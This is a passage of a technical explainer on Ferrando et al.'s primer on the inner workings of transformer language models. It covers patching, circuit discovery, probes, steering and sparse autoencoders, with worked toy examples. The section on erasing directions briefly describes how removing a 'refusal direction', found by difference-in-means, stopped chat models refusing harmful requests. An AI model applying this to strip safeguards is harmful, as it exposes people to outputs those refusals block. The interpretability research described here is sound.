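# Ferrando et al.'s 2024 primer on the inner workings of transformer language models

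## What is the primer, and how is it used?

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), "the primer" for short, surveys research on how language models work internally to turn input text into predictions. Transformers are the family of neural networks behind GPT, Claude, Gemini and almost every other large language model. Training sets the billions of numbers inside such a network, so its developers can inspect every one and still be unable to explain why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the field that works on this problem. The primer explains the field's methods in a single notation, then lists the internal mechanisms that researchers had found with them.

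Javier Ferrando of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona wrote the primer with Gabriele Sarti and Arianna Bisazza of the University of Groningen and Marta Costa-jussà of Meta. They posted the first version on 30 April 2024, a second on 2 May and a third on 13 October. The third version's file is only 5 kilobytes larger than the first, which suggests a light revision, so most of the text probably describes the field as it stood in spring 2024. The primer has stayed a preprint; dblp, a bibliography of computer science papers, lists no journal or conference for it.

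Ferrando et al. call the primer a concise technical introduction. Readers need linear algebra and some acquaintance with neural networks, because most methods appear as equations. It suits someone who is about to start research in this area, or who already knows one part of it and wants to see how the other parts connect. Different groups had often used different symbols for the same object, and much of the primer's value comes from rewriting their work in a single notation.

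### Localizing and decoding

The primer sorts methods by two aims. Localizing means finding which input words or parts of the model caused a prediction. Decoding means finding what information an internal representation holds.

The prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model completes with "trumpet", illustrates the difference. The example comes from *Week 1*, the opening unit of Northeastern University's Neural Mechanics course. To localize, a researcher might measure how much the prediction depends on "Davis" and how much on "plays", or switch off parts of the model one at a time and check whether "trumpet" remains the top prediction. To decode, a researcher would take the list of numbers the model has computed for the position of "the" halfway through the computation and test whether it already contains information about brass instruments.

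Neither kind of answer can replace the other. A representation can contain information that doesn't affect the output, and a part of the model can matter a lot to a prediction without anyone knowing what it contributes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from internal values. A probe shows only that the information can be extracted. To get evidence about the mechanism, researchers also have to alter the internal values along the direction the probe found and check what happens to the output. Many studies therefore do some of each, and the division is best treated as a way to organize the chapters.

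After the methods, the primer catalogues mechanisms by part of the model, covering attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, and then describes behaviours that need several parts working together. It ends with a list of software tools and a short discussion.

### The model the primer starts from

Understanding this requires some knowledge of how a transformer turns a prompt into a prediction. The primer covers decoder-only models, which produce text from left to right and predict each token from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. If each word of the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" is one token, the model uses those four tokens to predict the fifth. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use because it is easy to run, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

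The model first looks up each token in its embedding matrix, $W_E$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small each row holds 768 numbers, so the four words become four vectors of that length. GPT-2 then adds to each one a vector that marks its position. Many newer models encode position inside the attention step instead, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a later survey of the field.

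Each of the four vectors then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. If $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, then (leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization)

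$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is the vector kept for each token position, and every part of the model adds its output to it. The order matters in these equations because the feed-forward block receives the vector after attention has added its output. The pseudocode in Northeastern University's tutorial instead feeds the same vector to both blocks, which is how some models work, but not GPT-2.

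An attention block consists of several attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. A head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and the primer follows earlier work in splitting it into two pieces that researchers can study separately. The QK circuit determines where the head looks. For the current position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including it, the head computes a score

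$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the head's width, 64 in GPT-2 small. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1: it raises the number *e* to each score and divides by the total. The OV circuit determines what the head copies. The head multiplies each position's vector by a second matrix, $W_{OV}$, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at position $i$:

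$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

Suppose that, at the position of "the", a head gives "Miles" a score of 2, "Davis" 3, "plays" 1 and "the" itself 0. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.24, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.03. Nearly two thirds of what the head adds at "the" is then a transformed copy of the vector at "Davis". If earlier layers have added information about trumpet players at "Davis", the head can copy it to "the", where the model predicts the next word. The attention weights alone do not show whether this happened, because another head could have the same weights but a different OV circuit, and copy only the fact that "Davis" begins with a capital letter.

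Each of the two matrices is a product of two smaller ones. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}$ combines its value and output matrices. In GPT-2 small, both products are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, so a single head can match and copy only a small part of what the residual stream contains.

The feed-forward block comes next, and the primer presents it as a key-value memory, an idea that Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. The block has a few thousand neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small), and each neuron $u$ has a key vector $k_u$ and a value vector $v_u$:

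$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u.$$

The dot product measures how well the current vector matches the key. The function $g$ keeps large positive matches and reduces most others to near zero. The result sets how much of the value vector the block adds to the stream. A hypothetical neuron might have a key that matches vectors for jazz musicians and a value that makes the names of instruments more likely, though real neurons are seldom so tidy. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the formula needs amending for many newer models, which use gated feed-forward blocks. These have an extra matrix, so a neuron's activation is the product of two matches rather than a function of one.

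After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "the", by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With a toy vocabulary of three words and logits of 5 for "trumpet", 4 for "piano" and 2 for "blues", the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Because every block only adds to the residual stream, each logit is a sum of contributions from individual parts of the model, and many of the methods for localizing depend on this.

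The notation table in the primer's Appendix A swaps the shapes of the embedding and unembedding matrices. The main text correctly gives the embedding matrix one row per vocabulary token and one column per vector dimension (50,257 by 768 for GPT-2 small), and the unembedding matrix the reverse shape. The primer writes vectors as rows and multiplies them by matrices on the right, so a vector of 768 numbers can multiply only an unembedding matrix with 768 rows. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same shapes as the primer's main text. The mistake is easy to miss in GPT-2, which uses one matrix for both, transposing it for unembedding. Zhang and colleagues make a similar mistake in their survey. They describe a neuron's key as a row of the feed-forward input matrix, but by their own stated dimensions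 it must be a column.

### What the authors brought from machine translation

The authors came to this subject largely from machine translation, where researchers have long wanted to know which words of the source sentence produced which words of the translation. A translation model also conditions on the part of the translation it has already written, so researchers have to separate the effects of two inputs. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for interpreting both and applies it to bilingual and multilingual transformers. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues traced predictions back to the context. They also found that feed-forward blocks learn features that help the model predict grammatically acceptable words. On translation models,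 their method recovered alignments between source and target words much like the ones people draw. Bisazza's publication list at the University of Groningen also includes both comparisons of translation models and work on Inseq, a toolkit for attributing generated text to its inputs.

This background probably explains why the primer covers input attribution (measuring how much each input token mattered to a prediction) as fully as methods that examine the model's internal components. Surveys from the mechanistic interpretability tradition, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations into steps a person can follow, tend to give it less room. Barez and colleagues discuss input attribution but leave it out of their in-depth coverage because it identifies which inputs matter, not the computation that connects them to the output. That is reasonable for readers trying to understand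 circuits, but attribution may be what matters to someone who wants to know which sentence of a long document a summary came from.

The software section is just as broad. It covers libraries for input attribution, such as Captum and Inseq, and libraries for reading and changing internal values while a model runs, such as TransformerLens, NNsight and Pyvene. Primer co-authors Sarti and Bisazza worked on Inseq, and Ferrando co-authored the LM Transparency Tool, also listed, which is an interactive program for inspecting a model's prediction process. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier tools for each dealing with an isolated part of that process. Software lists go out of date quickly, so a newcomer should check which of these libraries still support current models before choosing one.

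### Other surveys

The title echoes that of *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey with Anna Rogers as lead author. It covered more than 150 studies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the words on both sides. Its topics included the knowledge of language and the world that BERT acquires, where that knowledge might be stored, changes to the model's architecture and training, and how far the model can be shrunk without losing much performance. The 2024 primer covers models that generate text, leaves out nearly all the engineering, and spends much more of its length on how the methods work. Unlike the primer, which has not been formally published, the BERT survey appeared in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

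Two further surveys came out within months of the primer. In one of them, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) cover many of the same techniques but ask how useful they are for making AI systems safe, and they discuss the risk that interpretability could speed up the development of more capable AI. They describe the primer as a concise technical introduction that their review complements. The two works define "feature" slightly differently. In the primer, as in most of the literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually one that humans can interpret. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not humans can interpret them, because they expect models that surpass people to have features no human can understand. A reader who moves between the primer and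 their review can therefore misread a sentence about how many features a model has.

Rai and colleagues wrote for beginners and arranged their material by task. For studying a feature or a circuit (a set of parts that together carry out a task), they give a workflow with suitable techniques at each step, followed by worked case studies. They fairly describe the primer as organised by technique. Compared with arrangement by task, this makes it easier to look up what activation patching is but harder to decide whether to use it.

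The most recent of these surveys, by Barez and colleagues (2026), is also by far the longest. It covers methods up to the middle of 2026, and its central question is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It includes much that the primer treats briefly or that came after it, such as tools that describe a model's internal states in ordinary language and a framework for judging how strong a mechanistic claim is. Barez and colleagues list the primer among the surveys they build on. Their survey is now the better source on the state of the field, though the primer is still the shorter introduction for a reader who wants the equations.

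### In courses and in later papers

The primer is required reading in the first week of Northeastern University's Neural Mechanics course, along with the 2020 blog post that introduced the logit lens (a way of reading a model's intermediate layers) and a study of multilingual models. The course page recommends the primer as an accessible overview, "establishing shared vocabulary for the course". The 2021 paper that introduced much of that vocabulary, including the residual stream and the QK and OV circuits, is optional reading, with a warning that it is dense.

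Geva and Gottesman's (2025) graduate course at Tel Aviv University, *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, covers many of the same topics as the primer, from probing, attention heads and feed-forward blocks to circuits and factual recall, but its main readings each week are research papers. The week on feed-forward blocks opens with Geva's own key-value memory paper. The primer is not on the reading list, although a survey of attention heads appears as extra reading. The likely reason is that students take on roles and argue about individual papers, as a research group would, and a survey gives them less to argue about.

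Later papers borrow from the primer much as the Northeastern course does. Zhang and colleagues base their diagram of a transformer block on the primer's, and cite the primer in their opening paragraph when they explain mechanistic interpretability. Two courses and a handful of surveys are a small sample, but all of them except the Tel Aviv course use the primer's terms and its picture of the model. None of them relies on it as the authority for a particular finding.

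### The charge that it only observes

Zhang and colleagues also criticise the primer. They divide earlier surveys into two groups and put the primer with those on theory and foundations. They write that these surveys mostly pursue understanding for its own sake and typically treat mechanistic interpretability as "an observational science", without addressing how to use its findings to improve models. Their own survey covers locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, changing them, and applications in alignment, capability and efficiency. It also tags more than 200 papers by the methods they use.

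Some of the methods in the primer involve changing the model's internal values or weights. The primer covers activation patching at length, an experiment in which researchers replace an internal value with one from another run and measure how the prediction changes. It also discusses steering, where researchers add a vector to the residual stream to push the output in some direction, and model editing, where they rewrite some of the weights so that the model gives a different answer to a factual question.

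The charge is more accurate as a description of the primer's priorities. In their own comparison of the same surveys, Rai and colleagues mark applications as "Not a focus" for the primer and call its discussion of future research brief. The primer covers steering and editing where they help explain a mechanism. It provides references, but no procedure, for making a model more truthful or cheaper to run.

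Like their critics, Ferrando et al. hold that the final test of interpretability's insights is whether they help people debug models and make them safer. They say this in their closing section but leave most of the testing to others. It was still largely undone in 2026, when Barez and colleagues wrote that many studies assume mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems and that hardly anyone had tested the assumption.

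## How can one find what produced a prediction?

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary". To explain why, the primer first covers input attribution, which scores the words of the prompt, and then the model's components.

### Which words mattered

The method that needs the least computation uses gradients. For each token, the gradient measures how fast the logit for "Mary" changes as that token's embedding changes. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for all tokens. Each token's gradient is a vector, and researchers usually take its length as the token's score, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to that token. They can also take the gradient's dot product with the embedding, which estimates how much the token contributed to the prediction.

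Gradients mislead when the model's response has levelled off. The second "John" might settle the prediction so firmly that small changes to its embedding make no difference, and its score would then be close to zero. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\tilde{x}$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_w\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha,$$

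where $f_w$ is the logit of the predicted token $w$. Researchers approximate the integral in steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass.

Another approach is to remove a token and run the model again. If removing the second "John" lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.7 to 0.4, that token scores 0.3. This takes one extra forward pass per token. SHAP, a method from game theory, needs many more because it averages a token's effect over combinations of the other tokens. All such methods can mislead because a sentence with missing tokens is unlike most of the text the model trained on, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles the intact sentence.

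Context-mixing methods use the model's attention instead, and need only a forward pass. Since attention weights alone do not show what a head copies, these methods also consider the length of the copied vector. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 gives a score of 0.3, while a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 4 gives 1.2. Researchers then combine the scores across layers, often with a procedure called attention rollout. According to the primer, context mixing did well compared with gradient and token-removal methods on classification benchmarks, though rollout has drawn criticism for its simple assumptions.

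All of these scores mix several reasons for a prediction. The words "gave an apple to" make any name more likely, which helps explain "Mary" but not why the model preferred her to John. In 2022 Yin and Neubig proposed a contrastive version, which takes the gradient of the difference between the two logits:

$$\text{score}_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\big(f_{\text{Mary}}(x) - f_{\text{John}}(x)\big) \big\rVert.$$

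Whatever raises both logits equally cancels out.

Input attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, and some hardly respond to changes in the model they are meant to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that SHAP and integrated gradients can be unreliable for predicting how a model would respond to a changed input. For example, if a function $f$ has a single input and the baseline is 0, both methods give the score $f(x) - f(0)$. A score of +2 could come from a function that is still rising at $x$ or from one that peaked earlier and is now falling, so it doesn't show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output. Changing the input and running the model would show this.

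### Splitting a logit into contributions

Since blocks only ever add to the residual stream, the final vector at the last position is the token's embedding $x^0$ plus the outputs $f^c$ of all the components $c$. The logit of a token $w$ is the dot product of this vector with $u_w$, the token's column in the unembedding matrix. Multiplying out the sum gives

$$\text{logit}_w = \Big(x^0 + \sum_c f^c\Big)\cdot u_w = x^0 \cdot u_w + \sum_c f^c \cdot u_w.$$

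Each term on the right is the direct logit attribution of one component, and a single forward pass gives all of them. The equation leaves out the final layer normalization, whose scale depends on the whole vector, so researchers treat that scale as a constant.

A toy model has two dimensions, one attention head and one feed-forward block. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "Mary" and (1, 0) for "John".

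| Component | Output | Adds to Mary | Adds to John | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention head | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Feed-forward block | (2, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | (3.5, 1) | 4.5 | 3.5 | +1 |

Mary's logit is 1 higher than John's because of the head. The feed-forward block reduces Mary's lead by adding 1 to Mary's logit and 2 to John's. The last column is the one to read, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

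Researchers can divide the contributions further. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they can measure how much of the +2 came from the position of "Mary". A feed-forward block's output is a sum over neurons, so they can measure each neuron's contribution too. But direct attribution misses any effect a component has through later components. The prediction could depend on an early head that contributes nothing directly but helps a later head find the right name.

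### Replacing a value and running the model again

Activation patching captures those indirect effects. It takes three forward passes, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run. For the corrupted run, a researcher might change the second "John" to "Sally", so that little in the prompt favors either Mary or John over the other. Suppose the toy model's head outputs (1, 0) on that prompt. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the head's output with (1, 0), and the model recomputes everything downstream.

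The feed-forward block takes the head's output as part of its input, so patching the head may also change the block's output. Suppose the block produces (2, 0) instead of (2, −1). The final vector is then (3.5, 0), both logits are 3.5, and Mary's lead has fallen from 1 to 0. Direct attribution credited the head with 2, but patching it reduced the lead by only 1.

Both numbers are right. The head's direct effect on the lead, with the feed-forward block held fixed, is 2. Its total effect is 1, because the block had been reducing Mary's lead by 1 and stopped when the head's signal disappeared. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In real models, other heads can also take over the function of a disabled head, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect in 2023. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was unimportant in the original run.

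The primer lists four sources for the replacement value:

- Resampling takes it from a run on another prompt, as in the example.
- Mean replacement uses the average over many such prompts.
- Zero replacement uses a vector of zeros.
- Noise replacement takes it from a run with random noise added to the input.

Replacing activations with zeros or noise can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a prediction may fail just because the model no longer works properly. Resampling avoids most of this problem, but the result depends on the other prompt. If that prompt contains "Sally", the experiment finds components that help choose between Mary and John. If it is an unrelated sentence about the weather, the experiment would also find components that make the model predict a name at all.

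Patching can run in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the prediction. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the prediction. Suppose two heads each supply enough information to produce "Mary". Noising one of them changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores "Mary". If the model needs both heads, noising either one loses "Mary", and denoising only one doesn't restore it. An experiment in one direction can therefore miss components that the other would find.

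### Finding the connections

To describe a circuit, researchers also need to know which components affect which others. Path patching replaces a head's output for some of the components that receive it and keeps the original output for the rest. In the toy model, the head's output can reach the logits directly or through the feed-forward block.

| Where the patched head output goes | Feed-forward output | Mary's lead |
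|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clean run) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Logits only | (2, −1) | −1 |
| Feed-forward block only | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Both | (2, 0) | 0 |

The direct path accounts for a fall of 2 and the path through the block accounts for a rise of 1, which add up to the total effect, a fall of 1.

A real model has far too many connections, or edges, for anyone to do this by hand. GPT-2 small has 32,491 (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted run. If this moves the model's output probabilities away from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes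 the edge. It then tests the next one. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It tends to miss components that work against the right answer, and its results depend heavily on the threshold, the metric and the corrupted prompts.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every patch at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

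$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the clean and corrupted runs, and the gradient measures how the loss responds to the input of $v$. This is a straight-line approximation, and it has the same weakness as gradients in input attribution: an edge gets a score near zero if the loss happens to be flat at the clean input. The variant EAP-IG borrows the remedy from integrated gradients and averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues tested both on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP overlooked the edge from the embedding to the first feed-forward block. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task, though exact patching still did better on the Mary-and-John task.

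Information flow routes, by Ferrando and Voita (2024), don't need a corrupted prompt. The method keeps an edge if the sender's output is very similar to the vector the receiver takes in, assuming that similarity reflects contribution. Because the method involves no patching, it also avoids self-repair, which could distort the result.

Patching can also be narrower than a whole component. If a model stores a property along one direction $u$ of length 1, researchers can replace only that part of a component's output $h$ with the part from another run, $h'$:

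$$\tilde{h} = h - (h\cdot u)\,u + (h'\cdot u)\,u.$$

In the toy model, with $u = (0, 1)$, $h = (1, 2)$ and $h' = (4, 0)$, the result is (1, 0), so only the second number changes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to use. A researcher first writes down an algorithm the model might follow, such as carrying the one in addition. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's makes the algorithm give 32 instead of 42. DAS searches for directions where the same swap inside the model makes it output 32.

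| Method | Passes per prompt | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward | Direct contributions are the ones of interest |
| Activation or path patching | 2 forward, plus 1 for each patch | The corrupted prompt isolates the behaviour |
| ACDC | About 1 forward for each edge | Testing edges one at a time, in a fixed order, finds the circuit |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward for all edges | Effects are roughly linear |
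| EAP-IG | About five times EAP, with the usual five steps | A few blended inputs capture the curve |
| Information flow routes | 1 forward | Similar vectors indicate contribution |
| DAS | Many forward and backward, for training | The proposed algorithm is right and its variables lie in linear subspaces |

### The 2025 benchmark

The primer could offer little guidance on which of these methods works best, because each group had tested its own method differently. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) presented the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common set of tests for these methods. Its main tasks are the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model the team trained to contain a known circuit.

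To score a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with values from a corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is then

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, and the numbers below are the average distance from 1 across sizes, so lower is better.

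| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Mary and John, Llama-3.1 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Information flow routes beat random circuits in eight of eleven settings, often narrowly. The test favours methods that use corrupted prompts, since it uses the same prompts to score circuits.

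Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, but they also point out that it scores each edge separately. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of what this can miss, involving three edges in GPT-2 small that matter for the Mary-and-John task. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

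A separate track of the benchmark tests methods for finding variables such as the carry. DAS did best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. When the variable was a city's continent, 75% of DAS swaps in Gemma-2 gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers. The figure was 66% for selecting individual dimensions of the original vector and 64% for selecting features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions). No method found convincing evidence of a carry in Gemma-2, and the evidence in Llama was weak, so the models may not carry the one at all.

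Later in 2025 the benchmark became a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Combining several methods' scores improved circuits, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples, but no entry won on both circuit metrics. Non-linear versions of DAS raised the continent score in Llama from 75% to 83% or 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find variables the model does not have, so the higher score may not mean a better explanation.

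ACDC was not among the benchmark's baselines, but it did far better than EAP-IG in a test by Makou and colleagues. They compared circuits of equal size in the open Pythia models, on a task of copying a repeated sequence of words. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered only 2–15%. The task and metric differ from the benchmark's, but circuit size probably matters too. ACDC's circuits in these models had roughly 3–9% of the edges, and circuits that small account for less than a tenth of the benchmark's average. A method could fail completely on circuits with less than 3% of the edges and lose only 0.03 points, so EAP-IG's benchmark score is weak evidence that it works well for small circuits.

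### Whether a task has one circuit

A model can have more than one circuit for a task, although researchers often write of "the" circuit. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits that handle the Mary-and-John task with every other edge set to zero, and penalized the search for reusing edges. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Established methods were also unstable. ACDC's circuit changed with the order in which it visited the heads, and EAP's changed with the names in the prompts.

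How much circuits differ depends partly on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. In these tests a circuit only had to make the right name more probable than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. When they trained it on the right answer alone, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. When they trained it to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. Many different circuits can pass a loose test, and the intact model need not rely on all of them equally.

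Circuits with different edges may also perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC 75 times on their copying task, varying how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked on the other's prompts, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A common evaluation shortcut keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected edges. They found that this shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

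Larger changes to the prompts give a different result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits EAP-IG found on one variant of a task were faithful on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. This suggests that models can solve variants of one task in different ways, though some of the failures may come from EAP-IG itself.

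A faithful circuit may also reveal little about its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but disabling one task's circuit damaged a second, unrelated task about as much as disabling the second task's own circuit did. These circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but varied too much between examples to describe a task as a whole.

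## How can one read what an internal representation contains?

Activation patching can show that a vector in the residual stream matters to a prediction without showing what the vector contains. For that, researchers use the decoding methods that the primer covers after its chapter on localizing.

### Probes

To build a probe that classifies sentiment, a researcher runs the model on sentences already labelled positive or negative and saves a residual stream vector $x$ from each, for instance at the last token in layer 6. A linear probe then learns a direction $u$ and an offset $b$ so that

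$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x\cdot u + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the positive sentences and close to 0 for the negative ones. Its accuracy on sentences outside the training set is the usual measure of how much the vectors reveal about sentiment.

A powerful probe can score well by learning the task itself. For example, a probe trained to label parts of speech can memorize that "table" is a noun if the vector merely identifies the word, even if the model never computed a part of speech. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe scores 97% on the real labels and 93% on the random ones, it may have mostly memorized words. If the random-label score is only 60%, the vectors probably make parts of speech easy to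 read.

Even a probe that passes this test shows only a correlation. A vector that identifies the word "dreadful" lets a probe predict negative sentiment, but later layers might use only the grammatical information in that vector. Researchers have recovered nearly complete parse trees from BERT's vectors, but this does not establish that BERT uses parse trees to fill in missing words.

### Erasing and adding a direction

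Linear probes succeed when a property lies along a direction in the vector space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models generally store features this way. Early evidence came in 2013 from word embeddings, where the vector for "Madrid" minus the vector for "Spain" plus the vector for "France" is close to the vector for "Paris".

If sentiment has a direction $u$ of length 1, a researcher can erase it by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along $u$:

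$$x' = x - (x\cdot u)\,u.$$

Suppose a representation is $x = (2, 1)$ and the sentiment direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, where a larger dot product with $u$ means more positive sentiment. Then $x\cdot u = 2$, and erasing the direction leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $u$ is 0. To steer the model towards negative text, the researcher subtracts a larger multiple of $u$, giving $x' = x - \alpha u$. With $\alpha = 3$, this gives $(0.2, -1.4)$, whose dot product with $u$ is −1. Tigges and colleagues showed in 2023 that this kind of subtraction is enough to make a model write text with the opposite sentiment.

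Both operations test whether the model uses the information the probe detected. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, the model became much worse at predicting text, so it had probably been relying on that information. The evidence is imperfect because erasing a direction also removes any other information that lies along it.

The difference-in-means method finds a direction without a probe. It averages the vectors for each of two sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with harmful and harmless instructions. After they removed the resulting direction from every component's output, chat models stopped refusing harmful requests.

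### Superposition

These methods require the researcher to name a feature in advance. Reading individual neurons would avoid this requirement, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. One reason is that a feature's direction may involve many neurons. Another is superposition, the storing of more features than a representation has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Experiments on toy models found superposition when each feature was rare in the training data. In a real model, Gurnee and colleagues found combinations of neurons in early layers that detect "social security" but not phrases containing just one of the two words.

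A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such features without labels. It rewrites a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers using $m$ learned directions, with $m$ larger than $d$:

$$h(z) = \text{ReLU}\big((z - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \text{SAE}(z) = h(z)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $h(z)$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimizes

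$$\lVert z - \text{SAE}(z)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h(z)\rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the strengths, so that most of them go to zero.

Three features in a plane illustrate why sparsity matters. Their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The dot product of any two is −0.5. The autoencoder uses these directions as both its encoder and decoder weights, and all its biases are zero.

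| Active features | Input | Match with each direction | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
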